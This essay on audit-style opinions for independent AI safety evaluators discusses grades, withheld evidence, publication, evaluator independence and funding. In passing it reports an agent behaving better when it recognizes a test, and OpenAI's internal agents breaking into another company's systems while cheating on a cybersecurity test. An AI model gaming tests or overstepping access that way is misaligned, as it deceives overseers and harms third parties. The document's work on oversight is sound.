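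The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Unlike the DSA, the accord isn't legally binding, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

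## What would a standard form of dissent in AI evaluation need?

Evaluators of AI models could borrow most features of an audit opinion, including fixed grades, the refusal to judge without evidence, and reasons printed beside the verdict. But the best-supported lesson from auditing is that the company under review shouldn't be able to punish an evaluator for a bad grade. The case for the other features rests more on inference, because researchers have rarely been able to test them separately.

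Developers and evaluators are already negotiating these terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The four research groups have different terms, so readers may find it hard to compare their conclusions.

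### Criteria and grades

A grade means little if the company being graded sets the standard. In the platform audits, for example, one auditor agreed by contract not to question its client's reading of the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for advanced AI. Until such criteria exist, an evaluator could judge whether the evidence supports the developer's own safety claims, as METR has done. But a developer could then avoid criticism by claiming very little, so the standard form would need a minimum list of claims that every developer must make.

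The evidence for fixed wording is indirect, because all the auditors in a country normally use the same words. But some users of the platform audits added a middle grade that the official scale lacks, which suggests demand for one.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, have already proposed four grades based on the language of financial auditing:

1. The evaluator had inadequate access.
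2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but evidence that it follows best practice is lacking.
4. The system follows best practice.

The first grade works like a disclaimer. The scale has no grade for a system that is sound except for one claim, and none for doubt about a system's future behavior. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a document-tagging tool that a company had already retired and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts and describe the results as exploratory. Neither tool resembles a major AI release, where the developer might strongly contest the grade.

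### When the developer withholds evidence

An evaluator that can't see records it needs should have to decline to give an opinion and say who withheld the records. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the IAASB and PCAOB standards as precedents. But when evidence is missing, those standards call for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion, not an adverse opinion.

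A disclaimer seems more honest, because the evaluator doesn't know what the missing records contain. But its consequences for the developer should be as serious as those of an adverse opinion, or a developer with damaging records will withhold them. That argument rests on incentives. The evidence that auditors can overuse disclaimers is better, since English councils received hundreds because of missed deadlines and platform auditors declined to judge the duties that regulators were investigating. The form should therefore distinguish a developer's refusal from an evaluator's lack of time.

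Some limits on access are reasonable. Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged legal communications and, in most cases, details of its models' architecture from METR, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the assessments but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

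Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its staff's working conditions for a six-week pilot. Such statements resemble an auditor's explanation of a scope limitation. A standard form should require evaluators to give this explanation, as auditors must, because an evaluator with only a right to give it might keep quiet to stay on good terms with the developer.

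The explanation should also appear beside the grade rather than in a general section of the report, which is where EY put its caveat about YouTube's algorithms. Nobody seems to have measured how many readers miss a caveat placed there.

### Publication

Securities law makes a US public company file its auditor's report, but an evaluator's right to publish usually depends on a contract. According to Clubic, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can only remove passages in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow redactions to protect confidential information, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable".

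A weakness in Apollo's terms is that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test, and there is no log to prove it, OpenAI can keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

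Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

A sensible minimum would let the developer redact evidence, but never the grade, the name of the disputed claim or the fact that something is missing.

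### The evaluator's future work

The audit record provides much stronger evidence on this point. Companies look for auditors who will give them favorable opinions, audit offices grow more slowly after criticizing clients, and partners who sign adverse opinions on clients' internal controls get worse assignments. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly when the factories they audited neither chose nor paid them, though other changes also contributed.

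Applying this to AI evaluators requires inferring that access can work like a fee. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also gets to approve individual members of some of the research teams. That could discourage an evaluator from sending its toughest critics.

Appointing the evaluator for a fixed term of several years would help, if the developer had to explain publicly any decision to end it early. The evaluator could then publish a letter stating whether it agreed with the explanation, as auditors of US public companies do when they leave.

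Evaluators may also need protection from lawsuits. A developer whose product suffered after an unfavorable report might sue, and most evaluators are small. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbor for evaluators who follow good practice, but warn against leaving nobody liable for harm. Auditors issued fewer going-concern warnings after Congress made it harder for investors to sue them, so removing all liability would be a mistake. The law could stop developers from suing over honest criticism while keeping evaluators liable for clean opinions they issue carelessly.

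### One release, four opinions

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent that writes software and also chats with the public. Its safety report concludes that the risk of severe harm is low, because

- the agent can't carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help;
- the developer's monitoring would catch the agent if it tampered with the company's systems; and
- the agent responds safely to users in distress, including teenagers.

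In the first version of the story, the evidence for the cyberattack and monitoring claims is good, but the developer tested the third claim only with adults. The evaluator gives a qualified opinion:

> In our opinion, except for the claim about users under 18, which the developer did not test, the evidence supports the developer's conclusion that the risk of severe harm is low.

A business that only wants the agent to write software can still rely on the rest. But some gaps can undermine the main conclusion. If the developer had tested its filters against requests for weapons only in English, an attacker might get past them by asking in French. A small error in a company's accounts usually has a small effect on the totals, but a safeguard with one gap may offer no protection. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the main conclusion would still hold if the unsupported claim were false.

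Now suppose that the evaluator gives the agent better tools and more attempts, and it completes 12 of 20 simulated attacks that the developer thought were beyond it. The developer had chosen light safeguards because it believed the agent was too weak to need stronger ones, so its whole argument fails. The evaluator gives an adverse opinion:

> In our opinion, the evidence does not support the developer's conclusion that the risk is low, because the agent completed attacks that the developer's argument assumes it cannot carry out.

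An opinion on the developer's evidence doesn't tell readers how high the risk is. METR once agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while finding its evidence inadequate, so the form should have a second line for the evaluator's own view of the risk, even if that view is only "we don't know".

In the third version, the developer refuses to hand over its records of how the agent behaved when employees used it. Without them, the evaluator can't judge the claim about tampering, and the main conclusion depends on that claim. It disclaims an opinion:

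> We do not express an opinion on the developer's conclusion. The developer refused to give us its records of the agent's internal use, and we could not get the evidence elsewhere.

Finally, suppose the evidence supports all three claims for the conditions tested, but the agent behaved better whenever it recognized that it was in a test. The developer's report discloses this. The evaluator gives a clean opinion on the test results and adds a warning:

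> In our opinion, the report fairly presents how the agent behaved in testing. As the report discloses, the agent behaved better when it recognized a test, which raises substantial doubt about whether the risk will remain low in the six months after release.

If the developer had left this finding out of its report, the evaluator should have given a qualified or adverse opinion, as an auditor should when a company hides its going-concern problems.

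### Should a bad grade block the release?

Auditors very rarely give negative opinions on US companies' accounts, where the SEC refuses them. They give them much more often on internal controls and online platforms, where such opinions carry no automatic penalty. These systems differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that when a negative opinion has heavy consequences, auditors and companies tend to negotiate their disagreements in private.

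If any exception blocked the agent's release, the developer could run the missing tests with teenagers' conversations and fix what it found, which would make the product safer before teenagers used it. It could also delete the claim or persuade the evaluator that the claim is immaterial. In each case, the public would see the same clean opinion and never learn that the developer had been ready to rely on an untested claim, which would be useful to know when reading the developer's next safety report. Other developers would also miss a chance to learn from the mistake.

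If an adverse opinion had no consequences, the developer could release the agent anyway and wait for the press coverage to stop.

A compromise is to attach different consequences to different grades:

| Opinion | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Qualified | The developer must publish a reply and a timetable within a month |
| Adverse | No release until the developer fixes the problem and the evaluator grades it again |
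| Disclaimer because the developer refused access | The same as for an adverse opinion |
| Clean, with substantial doubt | Release can go ahead, but the opinion expires after six months or a major change to the model |

The closest precedent is China's stock market, where a company can stay listed with a qualified opinion but can be delisted over a harsher one. Auditors there almost never use the harshest grade. Under similar rules, AI evaluators would probably also use the middle grade for most of their serious objections, so the reasons they give with it would matter a great deal.

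The evaluator could keep a public record by publishing its first grade beside the final one, much as METR now publishes two reviews. Developers might respond by showing evaluators informal drafts first, so the first grade should apply to whatever report the developer's executives had when they approved the release.

Blocking a release also does nothing about risks inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks could arise long before a model reaches the public. It cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught this. A developer would therefore also need an opinion before using a powerful model widely inside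 the company.

### How far does the comparison with accounts hold?

Accounts mostly report the past year under settled rules, whereas a safety conclusion predicts how a model will behave in conditions nobody has tested. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row (0.99 to the 300th power). At that rate, it would give about 10,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. This estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the tests, and attackers will look for ones that don't.

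The going-concern opinion is probably the closest model for dissent in AI evaluation. It separates what the auditor has checked from what might happen next, covers a limited period and doesn't require a numerical forecast. A safety report would have to separate test results from future risk in the same way, because developers often treat good results and low risk as a single conclusion. The evaluator should also have to state when it has no substantial doubt, as auditors will under the revised international standard, so that readers don't have to guess what its silence means.

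Auditors issue no going-concern opinion before about half of US bankruptcies, and most companies that receive one survive the next year. Researchers can calculate these rates because many companies fail. AI catastrophes should be much too rare for that, so researchers would have to check evaluators' warnings against more common events, such as security incidents.

A warning may work better for AI than for companies in one respect. A going-concern opinion can frighten lenders and so help cause the company's failure, while a warning about an AI model is more likely to make its users careful. But too much detail could show attackers which weaknesses to exploit.

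An opinion on an AI model also goes out of date faster than one on a company's accounts. A company's 2025 accounts stay the same unless someone corrects them, but a developer may change its model within days of the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion should lapse automatically when an assumption behind it no longer holds, though they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count.

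### Is it too early for a standard form?

A fixed scale could make immature tests look more reliable than they are. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of complete AI systems, found that over 66 percent were concepts or proposals, and that more than half of the documents didn't specify the auditor's role. Governments have started to publish guidance for evaluators, but *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated tests. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results or how to measure a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and an evaluator would need both to reach a verdict on safety.

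ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) set out steps for adapting financial auditing to AI, but progress has been slow. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, as an early "bronze standard" and calls for a much more detailed one. Financial auditors, however, use the term "substantial doubt" every year without a numerical threshold for it. Evaluators could similarly agree on the grades now and keep improving the tests.

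Boilerplate is hard to prevent. Auditors' descriptions of critical audit matters are often generic, even though the rules require each one to be specific to the audit. A standard form for dissent in AI evaluation could require the evaluator to state the disputed claim, the test and the result, which would at least make empty wording easier to spot.

A single grade can also suggest more precision than the evidence allows. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose adding a grade for the auditor's independence. They would score the auditor on who controls it, whether it relies on the same AI models and tools as the company it audits, and whether anyone can verify the evidence. The lowest of the three scores becomes the overall grade.

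The question about tools matters in practice because the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident handed much of its analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones. Grading auditors by their lowest score stops them from hiding a serious weakness in an average, but it could also give nearly all of them a low grade, as happened with the platforms. Publishing all three scores would avoid this.

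Nobody yet knows how consistently evaluators would use the opinion grades. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If two teams with the same files chose different grades in 40 of 100 cases, readers couldn't rely much on the difference between "qualified" and "adverse".

The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the most advanced AI. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An evaluator paid equally by five clients would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

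*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Changing who pays the evaluators wouldn't address that criticism. It might help to have two evaluators with different views grade the same model on the same scale, and to publish both opinions.

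### Who should pay the evaluators?

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, while the non-profits it is talking to would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, but it also runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it. Mowshowitz has a similar concern about Goodfire, whose work for OpenAI looks to him like contracting because the main audience for that work is OpenAI's own researchers.

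In Appendix G of their paper, Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers, regulators' funds, business customers or an industry levy pay for audits instead of the audited company. They don't recommend any one of these because there is so little evidence, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. But it loses only up to the limit of its policy. An insurer that has promised to cover $500 million would bear 1 percent of a $50 billion disaster, so it has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or much more. They also expect insurance to work better for ordinary losses from using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund Brundage's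 institute and would presumably benefit from a larger role for insurers.

Business customers would each have a reason to wait for someone else to buy the evaluation, as scattered shareholders would with an audit.

A levy avoids this, and public companies already fund the PCAOB that way. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Forty thorough audits a year might cost $40 million. If the developers together earned $40 billion, a levy of 0.1 percent of their revenue would pay for them.

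Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led body, would provide the first money, and the fund could start without a new law. But if the Forum also chose the evaluators, developers would keep control over who evaluates them, which seems to be the power that matters most in auditing. Someone else should therefore assign the evaluators.

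The fund could assign evaluators at random for some releases and let developers choose them for others. A second team could then grade a sample of both without seeing the first team's verdict. If the evaluators that developers chose were more lenient, that result would be much better evidence than a comparison with accountants. With so few developers, it might take several years to collect enough releases.
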